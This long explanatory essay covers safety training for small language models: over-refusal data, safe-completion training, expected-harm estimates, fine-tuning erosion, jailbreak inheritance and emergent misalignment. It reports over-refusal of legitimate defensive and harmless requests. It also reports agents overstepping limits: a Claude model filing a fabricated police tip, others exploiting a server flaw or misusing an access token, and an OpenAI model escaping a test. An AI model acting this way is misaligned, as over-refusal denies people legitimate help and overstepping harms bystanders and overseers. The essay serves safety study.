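Over-refusal often does the most harm to people whose honest work resembles an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that students made while defending live computer systems in a national competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as well as outright refusals. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening (making a system more difficult to attack).

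Saying that the work was authorized seemed to make the models refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorization, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the mention from those requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models may react this way because attackers often make the same claim in jailbreaks.

The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, which were all large models from 2024. It therefore didn't measure how often a small model would refuse the same requests, but its results cast doubt on the idea that more capacity will solve over-refusal. A defender and an attacker may ask the same question about malware, and no model can tell from the words alone which of them is asking.

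A defender with several models can switch when one refuses. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model broke out of a test in July 2026 and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face used its usual cloud model to investigate, the model refused. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Bianco writes for Cisco's security business and wants companies to have more control over their models, but the case shows why access to a second model matters.

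People who use a small model offline often have no other model to turn to. Someone who asks a phone app for first aid advice in a place with no signal can't appeal a refusal or send the question to a stronger model. The developer won't see the refusal in its logs, so it may never fix the problem. By contrast, Anthropic could reduce needless switches on biology questions to Fable within two months because it ran the service. Technically skilled users can download a different open model, but most users of a phone app won't know which model it contains.

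Over-refusal also affects some groups more than others. On ToxiGen, a hate-speech test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. The related Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. Over-refusal can also vary by language. Gemma-3-12B refused 0.3% of the OR-Bench prompts in English and 3.1% in Spanish, though the Spanish estimate is very uncertain. Gemma-3-27B had a similar gap, so the language gap doesn't seem limited to small models.

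### Google's claim about Gemma 4

In its Gemma 4 model card, Google DeepMind reports that the new models are much safer than earlier Gemma models "while keeping unjustified refusals low". It also reports minimal policy violations at every size. If both claims hold for the phone-sized model, E2B, a developer can give a model that small serious safety training without making it tiresome to use.

In a post titled *Gemma 4 IT EXCESSIVE safety brainwashing*, a user on Google's developer forum complains that the E2B, E4B and 12B models consider safety on almost every prompt, including unrelated ones. The user finds Google's closed Gemini models less restrictive and thinks local models should get only the safety training that the law requires.

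Neither is strong evidence. Google has run the tests, but it has a product to promote and gives no refusal rates, overall or by size. The user gives no prompts or counts, and people satisfied with a model rarely post about it.

The two accounts may also both be true, because the user mainly objects to what the models write while thinking, not to refusals. A model can write several sentences about whether a cake recipe is dangerous, then provide the recipe and pass a refusal benchmark. On a phone, the extra text takes time and battery power. Because the weights are public, anyone could run XSTest and OR-Bench on all five sizes and count the words each model writes about safety.

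### Better data and partial answers

Many researchers reply that the tradeoff comes mostly from poor training data. A developer can add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, or teach the model to give the safe part of an answer instead of refusing.

OpenAI's safe-completion method takes the second approach. During reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues gave each answer the reward

r = h × s

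where h is a score for helpfulness and s a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. Detailed instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 and 1, for a reward of 0.2. A general overview of common methods might score 0.7 and 1, so the model learns to prefer the overview.

In a controlled comparison, training a model to give safe partial answers made it safer than refusal training did on requests that could serve good or bad ends, and worked about as well on openly malicious ones. The setup was similar to that of o4-mini, which was OpenAI's small tier but is a capable reasoning model of unpublished size. The paper describes outright refusal as appropriate for early models that could not reason. A very small model may be in a similar position, because it must know which details are dangerous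 to give a partial answer, but only has to recognize the request to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues tested partial answers on much smaller models. They wrote examples that explain the harmless reading of a request, answer it and warn about the harmful reading. They fine-tuned base models on a general dataset, with and without these examples. The scores below are percentages, and the safety column averages the published results of four tests.

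| Model | Harmless FalseReject prompts | Harmless OR-Bench prompts (hard set) | Safety on harmful prompts | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 70.1 → 95.6 | 56.5 → 69.6 | 93.9 → 95.3 | 40.3 → 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.5 → 99.2 | 53.3 → 77.5 | 97.8 → 98.7 | 68.5 → 68.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.4 → 98.8 | 44.6 → 64.7 | 98.3 → 98.8 | 52.2 → 54.0 |

All three models made fewer errors of both kinds. The smallest gained less on OR-Bench, which is the fairer test because its prompts come from a different source than the training data. It also lost about two points of general knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues instead used examples with long written reasoning, even the 0.5B model reached 99.9% on OR-Bench, with almost no loss of general ability.

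However, the scoring makes these results look better than they are, because it counts a safe partial answer as a success for both harmful and harmless prompts. A model that gave a cautious partial answer to every prompt would score 100% on both without distinguishing between them, and it would annoy people who asked ordinary questions.

Kim and Kim used a stricter standard, counting a partial refusal of a harmless prompt as a failure. Their small models improved a great deal by that standard, but they also complied more often with one set of harmful prompts. When Kim and Kim removed the apologies, compliance on that set rose from 5% to 10% for Gemma-2-2B and from 2% to 7% for Qwen2.5-3B, while the two large models stayed at 2% to 3%. On a second set of harmful prompts, all four models changed by only about one percentage point.

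Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added 915 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the STAR-1 data. In two models, apparently the 7B and 8B ones, the share of XSTest prompts handled without over-refusal rose from 69% to 78%, while the safety score fell from 94% to 90%.

Better data therefore works for small models, though it doesn't always reduce both errors at once. Small models may also need it more. When Wang and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their safety examples, the 8B model's safety score fell by 5 points and the 1.5B model's by 36. A developer that saves money by training its smallest model on refusals without reasoning could end up with a model that is less safe and more irritating to use.

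## Total harm when small models are widely used

A failure that does little harm in one conversation can do a lot of harm across millions. Small models are cheap to run, so they can be used very widely. This is the main reason to train them carefully even if they offer no uplift on weapons.

### The expected-harm formula

For any one kind of harm,

expected harm = N × s × f × h

where N is the number of uses, s is the share of uses that invite the harm, f is the share of those in which the model fails, and h is the harm that each failure adds to what would have happened anyway.

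Suppose a small model and a frontier model each have 100 million conversations. One in 10,000 touches on self-harm, and in one in a million the user asks for help with a weapon. These numbers and the failure rates in the table are invented.

| Harm | Model | Conversations that invite it | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Small | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| Self-harm | Frontier | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
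| Weapons | Small | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| Weapons | Frontier | 100 | 10% | 10 |

If a bad response to someone in crisis does the same harm whichever model wrote it, the small model does five times as much harm of this kind as the frontier model.

For weapons, h differs greatly between the two models. Suppose an attack would do $10 billion of damage, and one in 100,000 of the frontier model's failures leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Its 10 failures then do $1 million of expected damage. If the small model's answers are so poor that only one in 100 million of its failures leads to such an attack, its 70 failures do $7,000 of expected damage. The small model's expected harm is less than a hundredth of the frontier model's, even though it fails seven times as often.

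The self-harm result depends on two assumptions that could easily be wrong. With only 20 million conversations, the small model would fail 1,000 times, the same as the frontier model. A frontier model's failures might also be worse, because people may trust it more and larger models tend to be more persuasive. If each frontier failure did five times as much harm as a small-model failure, the totals would again be equal.

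The terms also affect one another. A free model that works offline will be used in some cases where a paid service would not, which raises N. People who want harmful content will look for a model that provides it, so a high failure rate can raise s.

### How many people use small models

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of the downloads. These are some of the totals as of May 23, 2026:

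| Model | Parameters | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 2B | 206.8 million |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1.5B | 175 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 152.4 million |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 108 million |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1B | 68.6 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120B | 37.8 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 24.8 million |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405B | 20.6 million |

Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, though. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including requests from automated programs. A company that loads Qwen3-0.6B each time it tests its software can add thousands of downloads without anyone talking to the model. Lambert and Brand note that a 1.5-billion-parameter model routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as a 400-billion-parameter one, partly for this reason. Counts can also be far too low, because an app maker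 can download a model once and put it on a million phones.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal data, which excludes duplicate downloads and is more precise than the public counts. But even a perfect count of downloads would not show how many conversations followed. Companies' own announcements can be even harder to interpret. In *Introducing Gemma 3*, Farabet and Warkentin (2025) report over 100 million downloads of Google's Gemma models in about a year, but do not break the figure down by model size.

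Many downloads are also of versions that had no safety training. Meta released Llama 3.2 1B as a chat model and as a base model, which it pretrained but did not teach to refuse anything. The base model accounts for 52.4 million of the two versions' 121 million downloads. Meta's page for it showed nearly 1.5 million downloads in one month in the summer of 2026, almost two years after its release. Most people who download a base model probably want to study it or train it further, but more refusal training on the chat model would not change the model they download.

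On OpenRouter, however, a service that passes requests on to many different models, *State of AI* (2026) found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share of open-model traffic. In June 2025, according to Lambert and Brand, two large DeepSeek models handled as much as 75.6% of the tokens processed by the service's leading open models. But someone who can run a small model free on a laptop has little reason to pay for it through OpenRouter. *State of AI* also warns that total use of small models may have grown even as their share on OpenRouter fell.

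We therefore know that small models are widely available, but not whether they have more or fewer conversations than large ones.

The share of conversations that invite a given harm is also uncertain. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This is a share of users, not conversations, so it can't be used directly in the formula. The figure could be much higher for a companion app and much lower for a program that summarizes email.

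### Responses to people in crisis

Responding well to someone in crisis depends partly on capability, but even frontier models often do it badly. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 of them on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which clinicians wrote the user's side. Each conversation had its own list of things a good response should do, weighted by importance. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model met 71.4%, while clinicians' own responses met 98.7%.

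In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still missed at least one step for directing the person to help. Rein and colleagues point out that most safety benchmarks mainly score refusals. A model that says only that it can't discuss suicide would do well on such a benchmark without helping the person, so f should include cold refusals as well as dangerous advice.

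Models of the same generation can differ greatly in how often they give harmful responses. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-5 responded harmfully to 12% of test prompts about suicide and self-harm, compared with 44% for GPT-5.1, 29% for GPT-5.2 and 0.4% for Ash, an AI made for mental health support. These prompts probe for harmful content, so the rates in ordinary conversations would probably be lower.

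A large model can also respond very badly to users with psychological problems. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested four models on simulated users with problems such as addiction, depression and psychosis. GPT-5 improved the situation in 86.7% of the responses that had a clear effect either way. Euryale, a derivative of Llama 3, has 70 billion parameters, roughly 60 times as many as Llama 3.2 1B. It made things worse in 86.5% of its responses in the most extreme scenarios, which involved homicide, and improved the situation only about 26% of the time in the others.

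The smallest of these four models was Gemma 3 27B, and Rein and colleagues tested only frontier models. The difference between 50% and 10% in the example above is therefore a guess. A developer could measure the actual difference by running the DistressBench conversations on every size in one model family.

A developer with little time for such tests should probably start with self-harm. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), every model gave more harmful or inappropriate responses about self-harm than about any other category, including suicidal thoughts. Most models did best on anxiety and substance abuse.

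### Fraud, sexual content and talking toys

A scam message has to be fluent and cheap to produce, and a small model can manage both. In Pal's tests, Qwen2.5-7B complied with most fraud requests wrapped in jailbreak templates. The average harm per message is tiny, since most people ignore it and the scammer could have written something similar by hand. But suppose a model lets a gang send a million extra messages, and one recipient in 100,000 loses $2,000. The gang then takes $20,000 from 10 people, or two cents per message. A frontier model might write a more convincing message, but the company running it can detect and close an account that asks for thousands of them.

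It is hard to find out which models scammers use. The victim sees only the finished message, which usually gives no sign of whether a model wrote it, or which one.

Sexual content involving minors also takes little capability to produce. A model that can write a simple story can write one that sexualizes a child, and a chatbot can send sexual messages to a child who is using it. Meta had experts red-team Llama 3 for child safety, using several kinds of attack in several languages, but its model card for the 1B and 3B models has no results by size. Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes varied widely in how often they refused dangerous requests, so developers should repeat these tests on each size they release.

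Toys and companion apps may combine several of these harms, because their users include children and lonely people. In November 2025, the US consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear, had told testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed explicit sexual topics. The bear used GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model. The parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI over the same model in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility.

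Both cases involve a model at or near the frontier when it was released. They show that high capability doesn't prevent everyday harms, but they are not evidence that small models cause more of them. After the PIRG report, OpenAI suspended the toymaker's access to its models, which the developer of an open-weight model could not have done.

### The false homicide tip

In the clearest public case with a small-tier model, an automated test in July 2026 led Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

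Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic told it not to sign up or log in anywhere, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but did not prohibit it from submitting forms.

One of the random pages was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the killer's description near a street named on the page, though the page gave no such description. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on July 18.

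ABC News reported in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) that the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28. The police say Anthropic told them on October 7, but Anthropic says it was October 8. Anthropic published its account on October 9. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to ABC News. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) also quotes their statement that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

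Anthropic thinks the model was probably producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though it says further analysis could change this view. If the current view is right, refusal training would not have helped much, because nobody had made a harmful request. The model needed to treat a form on a real police site as having consequences, or the test needed to block the submission. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring, and it is changing its training. It also built tools that, in its tests, blocked all the cases it described.

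The incident fits the formula well. Submitting a form takes very little capability, and an agent that visits random pages thousands of times will eventually reach one where a made-up entry could do harm. The actual harm was small because the tip went to spam. If a detective had read it, it could have wasted hours of work or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

This case does not show that small models make worse agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also covers other Claude models, and some of their actions took much more skill. When Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's website, it found a flaw in a script on the server and exploited the flaw to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying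 the required fee.

Anthropic considers all of these cases much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year. When it recreated one of those incidents, which involved Mythos 5, in a simulation, two newer large models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates the company found concerning. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently in a real one.

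The October report describes examples, and comparing the models would require knowing how many runs each had. But the examples suggest how capability can change the kind of harm. Haiku 4.5 filled in a form that anyone could have, while Mythos Preview broke into a server.

### Would people just use another model?

One objection is that safety training on a small model prevents little harm, because anyone it refuses can use another model. The formula already allows for this, since h counts only the harm that a failure adds. We can write

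h = (1 − r) × H

where H is the full harm of a failure and r is the chance that the same harm would have happened anyway, through another model or some other means.

Suppose extra training prevents 3,000 failures. If they are all answers to scammers, and 95% of the scammers would have switched to an uncensored model, the training prevents the harm from only 150 of them. If they are all bad responses to people in crisis, and only 10% of those people would have received equally bad advice elsewhere, it prevents the harm from 2,700. These percentages are invented, but there is good reason to expect a large difference between the two cases, because scammers look for a model that will comply, while people in crisis use whatever model is in the app and aren't trying to get a harmful answer.

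The objection is therefore much stronger against refusal training than against teaching a model to respond well to vulnerable users. It is also less convincing as a policy for the whole industry, because if every developer used the others' careless models as an excuse, none would have much reason to safety-train its own. This reply applies less to fraud, since uncensored models are already available and will remain so whatever developers do next.

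### Whose job is it?

Another objection is that the company that builds an app should prevent these harms, because it knows who the users are. A homework helper for ten-year-olds needs different rules from a tool for programmers. The app maker can check users' ages, show the right crisis line for each country and cut off people who abuse the service. California's law on companion chatbots puts its duties on the operator for similar reasons.

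Meta largely takes this view. In its model card, Meta tells app makers that they are "in the driver's seat" on safety, and recommends that they build their own test sets and add safeguards. Its license makes them solely responsible for deciding whether a use is appropriate. But Meta also gives a good reason for the model's developer to do part of the work: safety training reduces the workload for everyone who builds on the model.

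Safety training by the model's developer can save a lot of work. If 1,000 app makers each need two weeks to teach a model to respond properly to suicidal users, they spend 2,000 weeks in total. The developer might spend 50 weeks and do it better, because it has the original training data and more specialists. Many small app makers would not do this training at all if the developer didn't.

App makers also have a harder time adding safeguards on phones. An app that runs a 1-billion-parameter model may need extra memory for Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B, a safety classifier of about the same size. Some app makers will leave the classifier out to save memory and battery power.

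The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people can run open-weight models on their own computers, so there may also be no app maker. Someone who does this and later becomes suicidal is unlikely to have installed a safety classifier first. Without one, the only protection is what the developer trained into the model.

The model's developer could reasonably handle what should be the same in almost every app, such as basic crisis responses and refusing to sexualize children, while the app maker handles what depends on its users. If the developer does its part badly, every app built on the model starts with the same weakness.

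### Harm that leaves no record

The best-known cases involve closed models, which is weak evidence that small open models aren't doing a lot of damage. We might not hear about the damage if they were, because no company keeps a log when someone runs a model on a laptop. If the model gives terrible advice, the conversation may exist only on that person's device, and nobody may think to look there.

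The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records, but they didn't know an AI had written it until Anthropic told them. Anthropic could tell them because it had a record of the test. If someone's home agent running an open-weight model had sent the same tip, it would probably have remained anonymous spam.

Harm from products is easier to trace than harm from private use. Meta's license requires companies that build on Llama to display "Built with Llama" on a related website, in the app or in its documentation. Investigators who know which toy or app caused a harm may therefore be able to identify the model family it used. They would still need the conversation to know what went wrong.

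The unrecorded harm may be small. A small model may have 100 million downloads and very few conversations with people in crisis, and a developer that assumed the worst about every unknown could justify almost any amount of work. But the developer can measure one term of the formula, the failure rate, without user data. It can run a few hundred written conversations through each model before release and have clinicians check a sample of the responses. If the smallest model fails on half of them, the developer can still fix the problem.

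## What fine-tuning does to a small model's safety training

A developer can measure how often its own small model fails, but many people will use a version that someone else has changed. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on new examples, merge it with another model or compress it, then publish the derivative. People who worry about this sometimes say safety problems "compound", which can mean two things.

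A model built from a small model can inherit its flaws. If a 1-billion-parameter model responds coldly to suicidal users, a study app and a companion app built on it probably will too, unless their makers notice. Fine-tuning can also erode the safety training, so a derivative may refuse less reliably than the original did, even if its maker used only harmless examples.

Every model fine-tuned from an original model starts with the benefit of its safety training, which is a reason to do more safety work on the original. However, fine-tuning can erode that training, which limits how much of the benefit survives.

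### The number of derivatives

Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models have too many derivatives for any developer to test by hand. Farabet and Warkentin counted more than 60,000 Gemma variants in March 2025. A year later, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen. Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google, with about 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. By December 1, 2026, the Qwen total had passed 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

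The totals depend heavily on what counts as a derivative. Hugging Face's March figure rises to over 200,000 if it includes every model tagged "Qwen". Fortune (2026) reported that in August Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, about twice Hugging Face's figure from that summer. Many derivatives are compressed copies meant to behave as much like the original as possible, and these mostly raise the problem of inheritance.

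Very few derivatives get much use. Across Hugging Face, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of models account for 99.2% of all downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Long chains of derivatives are uncommon too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 7% of downloads went to models with two or more rounds of changes.

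Some indirect evidence suggests that fine-tuned models inherit jailbreak vulnerabilities from the model they are built on. Chang and colleagues found that two models from the same pretraining run were much more likely to share their most effective jailbreak than two from separate runs. Someone who finds a jailbreak for Llama 3.2 1B therefore has good reason to try it on apps built from that model.

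### How harmless examples weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was the first well-known paper to show that fine-tuning can accidentally erode a model's safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful requests. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on openly harmful examples did far more damage. Ten such examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, for less than 20 cents.

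Fine-tuning a model on harmless tasks, such as writing emails or summarizing articles, can affect how it answers a request for a weapon. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. A model has to recognize a harmful request and then turn that recognition into a refusal. They argue that the second step depends on a narrow pathway near the model's output, which fine-tuning easily disrupts.

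In experiments, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could make attacks succeed at high rates while general ability fell only mildly. A few safety examples could then restore the refusals. The model apparently still recognized harmful requests, since so few examples would hardly be enough to teach it that skill from scratch.

Fine-tuning a small model for a realistic use can weaken its safety training. *SafeTune (2026)* reports that Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5% after the model was trained on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. A company building a medical chatbot could easily cause such a drop by accident, and would not find out if it tested only the medical answers.

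If every round of tuning kept the same share of refusals, the refusal rate after k rounds would be

R(k) = R(0) × sᵏ

where R(0) is the original rate and s is the share that survives each round. In the medical experiment, s is 57.5 / 87.0, or about 0.66, so a second round like the first would leave a refusal rate of about 38%. This would be compounding in the strict sense.

But real erosion may not follow this formula. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that safety usually got worse during the first two passes through the training data and then improved. Repeated passes through one dataset aren't the same as several developers each tuning the model for a different purpose, but the result shows that more tuning doesn't always mean less safety.

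### Whether small models lose more

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on five harmless datasets, including school mathematics, science questions and general instructions. Where possible, they chose tasks with checkable answers so they could compare safety in versions that had learned the task. Then they asked each version 1,840 harmful questions.

Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, gave more harmful answers on average after tuning. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B gave about as many as before, and Qwen-3-4B, which had given many harmful answers at first, became safer. The two Llama results fit the idea that small models are more fragile, but other studies don't show a consistent effect.

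*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging (2024)* compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion. After fine-tuning, the smaller Qwen models lost more safety than the larger ones, but the larger Gemma model lost more than the smaller one. A moderate increase in size doesn't seem to help when the training examples are harmful. *RefusalGuard (2026)* reports that ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data led to a severe loss of refusals in both the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models.

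The choice of model family may matter more. *Efficiency vs. Alignment (2025)* compared fine-tuning methods that change only a few parameters. Tuning sometimes reduced safety, sometimes improved it and sometimes made no difference. Gemma became less safe in all 11 categories of harm, while Llama held up best. The study doesn't show whether Llama held up better because Meta's safety training was sturdier or because the models differed in some other way.

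The measurements are also unreliable. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained some models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Those models often answered harmful questions with a single letter too, and the automated judge marked many of these useless answers as unsafe. Pal's judge had sometimes made the same mistake with incoherent answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that the measured loss of safety can change with the training data, the number of training passes and the test settings.

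We therefore don't have good evidence that small models as a group need extra protection against losing their safety training when fine-tuned. A developer can check its own model before release by fine-tuning it on a few ordinary datasets and repeating its safety tests.

### An audit of published derivatives

Most of these experiments used models the researchers had tuned themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) instead tested models others had published on Hugging Face. It compared eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B with the original chat models on 15 public benchmarks.

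The table shows each model's change in points relative to the original, and a negative number is always worse. The middle column measures willingness to answer harmless requests, so a negative number there means more over-refusal.

| Model | Safety | Answers to harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | | |
| Pretrained model, before chat training | −17.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
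| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Version with refusals deliberately weakened | −1.9 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Version tuned on harmful data | −2.7 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
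| DynaGuard-1.7B | +0.5 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama models. But that average includes the pretrained model, which never had Meta's chat training and so couldn't lose it. Without that model, the average loss is 3.1 points. Most of that loss comes from Aegis-SFT-DPO, whose scores for safety and general ability are close to the pretrained model's. Its developers may have started from the pretrained model, or their tuning may have erased most of what Meta had added. The other six models lost only 1.3 points on average.

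Meta's pretrained and chat models differ by 17.5 points, so most of these derivatives seem to have kept most of the safety that chat training added. That is encouraging for a developer deciding whether safety training the original model is worth the effort.

On average, the fine-tuned Qwen derivatives were slightly safer than the original model but about 20 points worse at answering harmless requests. Qwen3-1.7B-FC had the largest gain in safety and the largest increase in over-refusal, so it probably just refuses more requests of every kind.

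Twelve models can't represent hundreds of thousands, though. Han and Takahashi favored well-documented models, whose makers may also be more careful about safety. The researchers also deliberately included a few unsafe models. Surprisingly, the two of these in the table lost only two or three points, perhaps because their makers' methods were weak or because the original models already complied with many of the requests.

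Results are similarly mixed for larger fine-tuned models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control (2026)* compared medical models with the general models they were built from. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than their base models, while UltraMedical was safer. A developer therefore can't assume that medical training will preserve safety.

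### Emergent misalignment in small models

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior emergent misalignment.

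At first it wasn't clear whether small models could learn such a broad pattern. Turner, Soligo and colleagues tested this in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, then asked them open-ended questions on other subjects. The effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. In the strongest cases, about 40% of answers were misaligned and over 99% were coherent.

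One possible explanation is that "give harmful advice" is a simpler rule to learn than "give harmful advice, but only about medicine". A small model can follow the simpler rule just as a large one can.

Someone who builds a specialized app from a small model risks making the model harmful outside the app's subject. For example, a careless developer might train a health chatbot on answers scraped from a forum, many of them wrong. If enough of the answers are harmful, the chatbot could start giving bad advice about money or relationships too. Testing only its medical knowledge would not reveal this.

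Emergent misalignment is only a weak argument for more refusal training on the original model. Turner and colleagues started with chat models that already had their developers' safety training, and that training didn't prevent the effect. The person doing the fine-tuning is much better placed to prevent it, by checking the training examples and testing the fine-tuned model on unrelated subjects.

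Further training on harmless examples may help afterwards. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents (2026)* gives an example in which this lowered a judge's misalignment score from 95 to 55. But the answer that scored 95 described skydiving, which had nothing to do with the picture. The judge may have been giving high scores to confused answers as well as malicious ones, as the judge in the multiple-choice experiments did.

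### Deliberate removal and accidental erosion

These findings can support either less or more safety tuning for small models. If anyone can easily remove a small model's refusals, safety tuning does little to stop a determined abuser, and the developer may as well do less of it. But if most people who fine-tune the model weaken its refusals by accident, better safety training could protect a lot of users, so the developer should do more.

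The first half of the dilemma has strong support, since uncensored models are already easy to download. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) identified 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. Models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of the entries. The number of new ones rose from about 89 to about 338 a month after someone released software that automates removing the safeguards.

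The Safety Gap study supports the same conclusion, since a small amount of tuning removed most refusals from Llama models of every size. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a broader version of the argument in Hall's article *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. He doubts that limits on American developers would stop malicious people from getting comparable models elsewhere.

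But this argument applies equally to a large open-weight model, so a developer can't use it to justify less refusal training on a 3-billion-parameter open model than on a 300-billion-parameter one. It does show that refusals offer weak protection whenever the weights are public. If an open model contains enough knowledge to be dangerous, its developer has to limit that knowledge or withhold the weights. That is why OpenAI tested gpt-oss after removing its refusals.

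Not everyone who makes a harmful request is determined. Someone who angrily asks a phone app to write a threatening message may give up after a refusal. The models that 10a Labs found, including the copies, made up about half a percent of the public models on Hugging Face at the start of 2026. The true share is higher, because 10a Labs searched partly for telltale words in the models' names and descriptions, and a few of these models may be very popular. Even so, most people who publish a derivative don't seem to be trying to make it harmful.

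Harmless fine-tuning clearly can erode safety training by accident, but this is less common and less severe than the best-known experiments suggest. It is harder to tell whether better safety training in the original model makes its derivatives safer. Suppose a developer raises its model's refusal rate from 70% to 90%, and a later round of harmless tuning keeps 66% of the refusals, as in the medical experiment. The derivative's refusal rate rises from 46% to 59%, so 13 of the 20 extra points survive. If tuning instead brings every model down to the same low refusal rate, none of the extra points survive.

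A direct test would be to give copies of the same small model different amounts of safety training, then fine-tune them all on the same harmless data. None of the studies above did this. The Llama audit suggests that much of the safety training survives, but it can't show whether doubling the original training would have made the derivatives safer.

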